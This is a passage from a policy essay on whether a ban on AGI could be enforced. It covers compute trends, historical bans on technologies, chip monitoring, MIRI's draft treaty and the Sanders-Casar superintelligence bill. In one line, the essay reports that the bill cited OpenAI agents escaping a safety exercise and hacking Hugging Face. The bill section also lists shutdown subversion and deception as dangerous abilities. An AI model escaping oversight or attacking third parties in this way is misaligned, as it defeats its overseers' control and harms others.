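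Pooling resources affects who could build AGI without permission more than how easily they could hide. A project that needs 10,000 volunteers has to advertise, and some recruits could be informers or saboteurs. If governments tolerated such projects, a popular movement might achieve what no small group could afford, but otherwise it would have trouble finding and keeping volunteers.

### Waiting for the price to fall

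How long a poor group must wait before it can afford AGI depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. Suppose the first builder needed an amount *C*, and the group has a *G*th of that. If the requirement falls *g*-fold each year, then after *t* years it is *C*/*g*ᵗ. The group can afford it when *g*ᵗ = *G*, which gives

*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*).

| Group's shortfall in compute (*G*) | Wait if the requirement falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
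|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too little | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times too little | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times too little | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the compute shortfall, so a much poorer group waits only a few years longer. But even a group with a thousand times too little compute may not be very small. Epoch AI's highest estimate for a model is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4. A thousandth of that would still occupy about 160 of the $30,000 chips for three months, and those chips would cost nearly $5 million. A hobbyist who ran one such chip for a year would have about 40,000 times too little compute, and would wait 9.6 years at the 3-fold rate or 2.6 years at the 60-fold rate.

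The 3-fold rate matches the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. The faster rates are suppositions, but Epoch AI's list of models makes them hard to rule out. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 from March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, scored only slightly below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. That would be a fall of nearly 50-fold in a year, or about 20-fold a year counting from GPT-4's first release.

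Such comparisons can also produce absurd rates. In May 2025 an updated R1 equalled the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score would fall several thousand-fold in a year. Much of the difference must come from how the two companies worked rather than from three months of scientific progress. The high rates also depend on benchmark scores, which may overstate a small model's ability. If the developer trained the small model on a larger model's answers, counting only the small model's compute leaves out most of the compute used to produce that ability.

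The formula also assumes that the group's compute stays the same. If cheaper hardware let the group buy 1.5 times as much compute each year (an illustrative figure), the wait would be ln(*G*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(1.5)). For a thousandfold shortfall at the 3-fold rate, the wait would fall from 6.3 years to 4.6. The group would still fall further behind the frontier, because the largest training runs have been growing by more than 1.5 times a year.

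All these waits assume that research continues, and a ban might stop the laboratories that do most of it. Epoch AI attributes many of the most important advances to organisations with abundant compute. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed modern language models and models that reason at length before answering, and discovered that performance improves predictably with scale. Testing whether a new method works at scale takes large experiments. Some methods also save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a group limited to small runs would gain less from them.

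Some progress would continue under a ban. DeepSeek, which has far less compute than the leading American labs, has invented methods that reduce how much it needs. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Work on permitted forms of AI would also continue to produce ideas that apply to AGI. But if a ban halved the pace of progress, the 6.3-year wait would become 12.6 years.

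If a ban took effect before anyone had built AGI, nobody would know how much compute AGI required or which methods worked, so the clock in the formula would not have started. A single authorised developer would start it by building AGI. Even if the developer kept its methods secret, others would know that AGI was possible and might put far more effort into finding their own way to build it.

### Whether automated research will widen the gap

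If AI systems take over more of AI research, the laboratories with the best systems and the most compute may extend their lead over everyone else. They can run more copies of a better model than their competitors can, and use them to develop the next one. Epoch AI considers this a reason the gap in ability could grow even if the gap in compute stayed fixed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic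 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published version. METR gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for the company's overall speed-up. It warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up the work again. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

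METR studied one company and did not measure how far other developers were behind it. To illustrate how that gap could change, suppose a follower is six months behind and continues at the old speed, while the leader uses AI to advance twice as fast. After a year, the follower is 18 months behind, measured in months of progress at the old speed. If the follower also uses AI and advances one and a half times as fast as before, it is 12 months behind.

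Public models do not yet show a break of that size. Epoch AI's general measure went from three months to four, and Raschka's estimate for early December was again about three. But these figures exclude unreleased models. METR estimated a larger speed-up at Anthropic than the 1.7 times given in an earlier Anthropic document, partly because METR counted the newest unreleased models.

Secrecy may also widen the gap. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had withheld the causes of the speed-up partly because publishing them could give others "a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Small groups benefit from falling compute requirements only if they learn the methods that reduce them. If leading laboratories publish less and their AI systems find more of the improvements, outsiders would have to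 rediscover those methods with fewer machines.

Automation could also help small groups, because a released model that was good at research would supply skilled labour they could not hire. How much it helps depends on whether AI research is limited by good ideas or by the compute to test them. A few dozen copies of a capable assistant could do a great deal for a group with little hardware if ideas are scarce, but if compute is the limit, they would mostly produce proposals that the group could not test. Laboratories now spend a large share of their compute on experiments, which suggests that compute is at least part of the limit.

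A wider gap would make a small group less likely to build AGI first, but it would not prevent one from building it later. It could even allow a small group to build AGI sooner, because a faster leader would reach AGI earlier and may soon afterwards sell access to it, publish it or have it stolen.

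## How earlier attempts to withhold a technology fared

People who think that someone will build AGI whatever the rules say often argue from history that if enough people want a technology, somebody eventually builds it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a strong version of this case in *The future of AI is already written*, on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs and so has a stake in the conclusion. They point out that inventors often reach the same result independently, as Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France did in 1886 when they discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. They also estimate that the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

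Simultaneous invention suggests that one inventor holding back makes little difference. It doesn't show that a rule binding all inventors would fail, since neither Hall nor Héroult was breaking a law.

Despite their broader title, Barnett and colleagues conclude only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, though such efforts may delay it. They set aside nuclear power, which many countries restricted, because coal and gas can replace it, and human cloning, because any advantage would take decades to appear. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the claim hard to test. If every technology that was successfully withheld turns out to have offered too little advantage, no case could count against the claim. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates about AI's future are largely philosophical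 disagreements about the history of technology, but some versions of Barnett and colleagues' claim still fit that history much better than others.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built them, had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, mostly to produce small quantities of enriched uranium and plutonium. The Soviet Union and Britain both wanted the bomb and had scientists who understood the physics.

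In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed giving an international authority control of atomic energy. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for the authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and have the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. Baruch thought this monopoly would simplify inspection, because inspectors who saw anyone else doing dangerous work would know at once that it was illegal. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto.

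The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to ban the weapons first and consider enforcement afterwards, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The order mattered a great deal to both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) explains that the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, while Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources and left the American bombs in place until later. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

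Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed for any of several reasons, including mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Because the plan never took effect, it is evidence of how hard it is to agree on a monopoly while rivals are already racing, but not of whether the inspectors would have caught a country that cheated.

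Governments then tried something less ambitious. In 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement of this kind may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

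Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Four countries followed the United States in the 19 years to 1964. Only five more have built a bomb in the 62 years since, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If ten of these produced a bomb, between two-thirds and three-quarters did not.

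The treaty was only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Some relied on American protection instead, and others feared sanctions or attack. The treaty also failed to stop determined states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But the shortage of bomb material gave other governments time to act even when secrets leaked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Libya, which never built a weapon and gave up its programme in 2003.

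The history of nuclear weapons supports the prediction that some unauthorised developer will eventually succeed, but it is also strong evidence that rules can achieve a useful delay.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need no rare material. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to make them, and the two kinds of work can look alike from the outside. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nevertheless banned the weapons entirely, without creating a body of inspectors. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because officials doubted that biological weapons added much to a country with nuclear weapons.

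The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had broken the ban for nearly two decades, and other countries learned the details mainly through an accident, defectors and the collapse of the regime.

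A smaller group with the same ambition was much less successful. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had university-trained scientists and a fortune usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its members tried to make botulinum toxin and failed. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. Neighbours complained only of the smell. The cult then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

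The Soviet programme is good evidence for the premise that no authority can watch every country. Aum's failure counts against the premise that published knowledge, money and determination are enough, but it does not show that enforcement works. The police did not stop the anthrax attack, which failed because the cult got the biology wrong. This fits Goertzel and Pitt's suggestion that such groups seldom have the necessary skill.

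### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, businesses and ordinary computer users had reasons to want it, and by the 1990s it cost almost nothing to run. Governments had already failed to keep the underlying mathematics to themselves. In the early 1970s, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ secretly discovered public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. American academics worked it out independently and published it within a few years.

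US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, which people could export because the rules treated printed text differently from software. Readers abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority decode them, but few people bought it. By early 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

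Barnett and colleagues correctly cite this as a case in which prevention failed, but they exaggerate some details. They write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case, Zimmermann's, officials investigated for about three years and brought no charges. They also say the effort collapsed within five years, whereas nearly nine passed between PGP's release and the relaxation of the rules in 2000. Because American companies shipped deliberately weakened software to foreign customers, the rules did delay strong encryption for many ordinary users, though they did little to delay anyone who went looking for it.

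The defeat was also partly political. Software companies complained of lost sales, and some judges held that the constitutional right to free speech protected source code. A more repressive government could have punished more people, but it could not have recalled the copies abroad. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the impossibility argument.

### Edited human embryos

Editing embryos that would become children was banned before anyone had done it. CRISPR, a method introduced in 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made the work cheap enough for one small team. China's 2003 guidelines prohibited such editing but set no specific criminal penalty. Demand was weak because parents could usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

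In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing HIV to his children, so the medical case for the editing was poor. In 2019 a court found that He's team had forged ethical review documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. Bill Joy had counted on scientists to report forbidden work, but several American scientists who knew about He's plans beforehand did not alert the authorities.

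The prohibition failed to prevent the twins' birth, but for at least six years afterward no other team publicly claimed to have produced an edited child. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but he met official resistance and did not announce a pregnancy. The threat of professional disgrace and prison probably deterred some people, though the benefit is so small that it is hard to separate deterrence from lack of interest.

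### The study of resisted technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects more cases of this kind in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each, somebody might have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of ethical objections or harms that would mainly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, investigated three. Geoengineering might cool the planet for $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent damage worth a thousand times as much, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building nuclear power plants about tenfold. Medical ethics boards discouraged trials that deliberately infect volunteers, although such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier.

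AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can powerfully restrain a technology, especially when regulations back them up. Scientists have particular influence while a field is young. But a norm that depends on a small community can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development. Because engineers built fewer nuclear reactors, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

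The study lists as its biggest weakness that it is unclear who was really tempted to develop these technologies. Society might gain trillions of dollars from a technology even though no company or government could collect enough of that to justify the effort. AI companies have a more direct incentive because they can charge for what their systems do. A reader commenting on Heninger's later essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly objected that a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win political support for restrictions than it was with nuclear power.

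The study also can't be used to estimate how often restraint works, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases in which it had worked. Its three successes do disprove the claim that people always build what would be valuable to them collectively. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists weapons and human genetic engineering, but only as plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated.

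The historical record is incomplete in both directions, which makes the proportion hard to calculate. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. Few people know, for instance, that the physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project was never practical, when the people in charge stopped it for political or moral reasons. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need analysis.

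On the other hand, successful cheating also leaves few records. If Soviet scientists had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the Biological Weapons Convention might look like a success today. Some other prohibition may look successful now only because its violators have kept quiet. Both kinds of missing case are hard to count, so we can't assume that they cancel out. It is safer to ask which conditions helped or hindered enforcement and whether they apply to AGI.

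### How AGI compares

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Strong encryption | Edited embryos | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | None | Few beyond a fertility clinic | Yes for now: thousands of advanced chips |
| Visibility of the work | High | Low | Very low | Low | High for large training runs, low for copying |
| Reward to the violator | Large for a threatened state | Doubtful for most | Small but immediate, for millions of users | Small | Potentially enormous |
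| Whether one success suffices to defeat the rule's purpose | Usually not | Possibly, with a contagious germ | Yes, once someone publishes it | No | Possibly |
| Whether others can copy the result | Designs only | Germs multiply, but skill spreads slowly | Perfectly, at almost no cost | The method only | Yes, if they have hardware to run it |

As long as training a leading model takes a large data centre, AGI resembles nuclear weapons in needing scarce inputs, but it is somewhat harder to monitor. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies already use AI throughout the economy, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology and used it in only a few places. An inspector who finds a uranium enrichment plant has a fairly good idea what it is for, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model might be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine.

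The reward for cheating on an AGI ban could be greater than in any of the four cases. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would similarly stop being useful. Developers can also sell less capable systems on the way to AGI, whereas an unfinished nuclear weapon has no value. Maas lists the absence of profitable intermediate products among the conditions that made earlier restraint easier.

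It is less certain that one successful developer would be enough to defeat a ban's purpose. Baruch assumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, and nine nuclear states have so far avoided a nuclear war. Two nuclear power plants carry roughly twice the risk of one, as AI Impacts observes, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a ban as effective as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still be inadequate, because several countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

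Because an AGI could be copied, it matters whether a ban comes before or after one is built. Of the four rules, only the embryo-editing ban came before anyone had done what it prohibited. A ban on AGI that took effect before anyone had built one would target a project that is expensive and, for now, fairly conspicuous. The nuclear record gives some reason to expect that such a ban could cause long delays, though the comparison is less reassuring because the reward for cheating would be greater with AGI. Once a developer has trained an AGI, its weights can leak as PGP did, and the people who receive them could skip the training, whereas Khan's customers still had to enrich their own uranium.

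## How a ban on AGI would be enforced

The shortage of bomb material gave governments time to act against states that wanted nuclear weapons. Most people who propose to enforce a ban on AGI hope that controlling computer chips would give governments time to act against anyone trying to build it.

### Why enforcement targets chips

A developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects and can't be copied that way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute the easiest of these inputs to control. Only a few companies make the chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, large collections of them are hard to hide, and officials can count them.

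The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, so Western governments could not control every chip without China's help.

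Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues measure a site's computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s is easy to find, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

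An inspector who knows the number and type of chips at a site can work out the largest model its owner could have trained since the last visit. If *N* chips each sustain *r* operations a second for *t* seconds, they perform *N* × *r* × *t* operations. Counting chips is useful only while powerful AI takes a lot of compute, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised systems could be dangerous without needing much.

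### What each measure can detect

The simplest measure is to make developers report large training runs, but this relies on developers being honest. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring reports from cloud companies as well, so that a regulator could notice a large customer that had reported nothing. They also suggest an international register of AI chips. If factories recorded every chip they made and owners recorded every transfer, officials could tell that a thousand chips were missing, but not where they were or what they were being used for.

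Inspectors who visit a data centre can check the chips against the register. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because developers can use the same hardware to train a model and to run it. But with present methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could measure this traffic, or insist on cables too slow for training. Inspectors could also monitor electricity use and repeat some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. These checks are much better at detecting training than at showing whether someone is using a finished model dangerously.

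Inspectors can use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to worry about, because developers can estimate compute in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Export controls detect less than inspections do, because licence records don't include smuggled chips. Their main use is to keep chips away from countries that refuse inspection. Controls on chipmaking machines have a longer effect, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones.

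Governments could also halt the construction of new data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would do this until Congress passed safeguards. Officials could easily check compliance, but a halt would not by itself stop companies from training more powerful models in existing data centres.

### The draft international agreement

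Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. In November 2025 they published the full text of a proposed agreement that the United States and China could lead. Its members would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability safely, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. Although the stated target is superintelligence, Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

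| Type of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

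These limits are well below current practice. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, took nearly six times as much compute to train as the draft would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better methods will make models trained within the limit more capable.

Before starting a monitored training run, the developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to the data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

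The draft would also require owners of more than 16 H100s, or equally powerful chips, to put them in declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep their existing data centres under supervision, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They consider two years slow enough to make illegal training of a new model impractical. But the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so the draft is much weaker against a small group that modifies an existing model than against one that trains its own.

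If a member suspected cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each one unanimously. As drafted, either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, though a veto would look suspicious. The other would then have to rely on satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

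Members could respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans and asset restrictions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they could also use cyber or military attacks against facilities developing superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after other methods had failed. The threat of attack might deter a small country. Attacking a nuclear power would seriously risk war, so the threat would be least credible against the two countries most able to build AGI.

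### Existing chips and countries that do not sign

Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians and ordinary police work to find the large stock of AI chips that already exists. Some earlier plans would track only new chips, because these will soon far outnumber the old. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total. They also think voluntary declarations would fail, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips. Hidden chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, so this problem should shrink if the controls on new chips hold.

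Countries that refuse to join are a more lasting problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Under their proposal, members would deny chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. Denying chips should work well against countries that cannot make their own, but a large country that could make them might see the denial as a reason to do so.

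As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no political will for such an agreement. MIRI suggests reaching it in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two governments would then start to share information about their most capable systems, notify each other of major training runs and test ways of checking limits before agreeing to binding ones. The early steps would be useful even if the negotiations later failed, but they would take time, and meanwhile training would become cheaper and chips would spread.

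### How long a ban should last

Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, perhaps decades. They suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend).

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July workshop paper, examines how such restrictions might end. Finke assumes that NATO members and China agree to limit training compute, while some countries outside the agreement retain a modest ability to develop advanced AI. Even a low limit would not fully pause AI progress, because models would continue to improve through better data and algorithms.

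None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Such conditions are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Requiring experts to agree that AI is safe is closer to what matters, but governments could dispute what the experts should decide and whether to accept their answer. A treaty might instead end after a period without AI accidents. But someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident, and a good record under the restrictions would be weak evidence that AI would be safe without them.

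Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A five-year limit would postpone a difficult negotiation until governments knew more. But developers who expected the limit to end could spend those years preparing to expand. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might not be long enough.

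The two proposals also differ on how a country could leave. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the other members could act to ensure that the departing country could no longer build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months, because companies have built a leading data centre in about that time and members might need to respond quickly if an outsider began to catch up. The shorter period would also help a member that wanted to leave to build AGI. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

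The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for an international slowdown, which is more modest than either proposal. One way to achieve it would be to limit training compute and raise the limit gradually, as Finke envisages. Companies might accept this more readily than a ban, but it would need similar inspections, because a developer who secretly exceeded the limit would still gain an advantage over everyone who obeyed it.

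### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new cabinet-level agency was operating and had issued safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and obtain approval before releasing them to the public.

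According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor leading AI systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violated or evaded the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

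Published accounts of the bill define superintelligence differently. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times based on the bill, instead describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also uses "exceeds". All three add a separate category, in different words, for systems powerful enough to destroy or disempower humanity. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, also includes systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

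If the law banned only systems that "exceed" people, a developer could argue that an AGI no better than a human worker was legal, at least once the temporary pause had ended. The government would then have to prove that the system surpassed people or could overpower them. Banning systems that "match" people would cover AGI, but a prosecutor might also try to apply this wider definition to existing models that equal people at many tasks but fail badly at others.

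Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Officials could test for these abilities before a system became a superintelligence, which would make the ban easier to enforce. But unless the law set a minimum level of ability to deceive, the ban would cover almost any chatbot, since even a simple one can produce a convincing falsehood.

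The bill's definition is based on what a system can do, whereas the MIRI draft mainly limits the compute used to train it. A test of ability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it may detect a dangerous system only after it has been built. The requirement to submit plans would help the agency oversee companies that obeyed the law. To find others, it would probably still have to monitor chips or data centres.

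American law also could not stop development in other countries. The bill's sponsors want the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls, but Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the United Nations that week, President Trump repeated his opposition to global control of AI and described its development as a race that the United States was winning.

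### Banning the release of weights

Governments could also ban the publication of model weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on).

A ban on releasing weights would be harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs. Training takes weeks or months at a physical site, so inspectors have time to find and stop it. Publishing weights can take less than a day and can't be undone. A release ban therefore has to deter people from publishing in the first place, which would be hardest with foreign companies and thieves.

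Governments could go further and ban people from possessing or using models that are already public, but to enforce this thoroughly, they would have to search private computers. Scher and colleagues do not think governments can stop people from using released models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications by enforcing the proposed 10²³ FLOP limit. Smaller modifications would fall below this limit. The earlier distillation example takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount that would require a report.

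The two bans would also affect different people. A ban on large training runs would apply to the leading laboratories as well as everyone else, and would prevent the most powerful models from existing. A ban on releasing weights would let the laboratories keep training these models but stop them from sharing the weights with outsiders. It could slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also make universities, small companies and countries without their own laboratories more dependent on a few suppliers. Someone who opposes exclusive control therefore has more reason to object to a release ban than to a training ban that applies equally to everyone.

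### Whether enforcement requires mass surveillance

Joy expected that verifying a ban would require a system of unprecedented scale, and Goertzel thought that stopping all development would take a global police state. Defenders of chip controls can reply that inspectors need to visit only large sites. Sastry and colleagues count threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

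This is a good reply as long as advanced training takes thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues point out that American officials already work permanently inside nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. Few people would consider that mass surveillance. Inspectors in data centres would see more sensitive information, since training data can include medical records and trade secrets, but they would not need to enter anyone's home.

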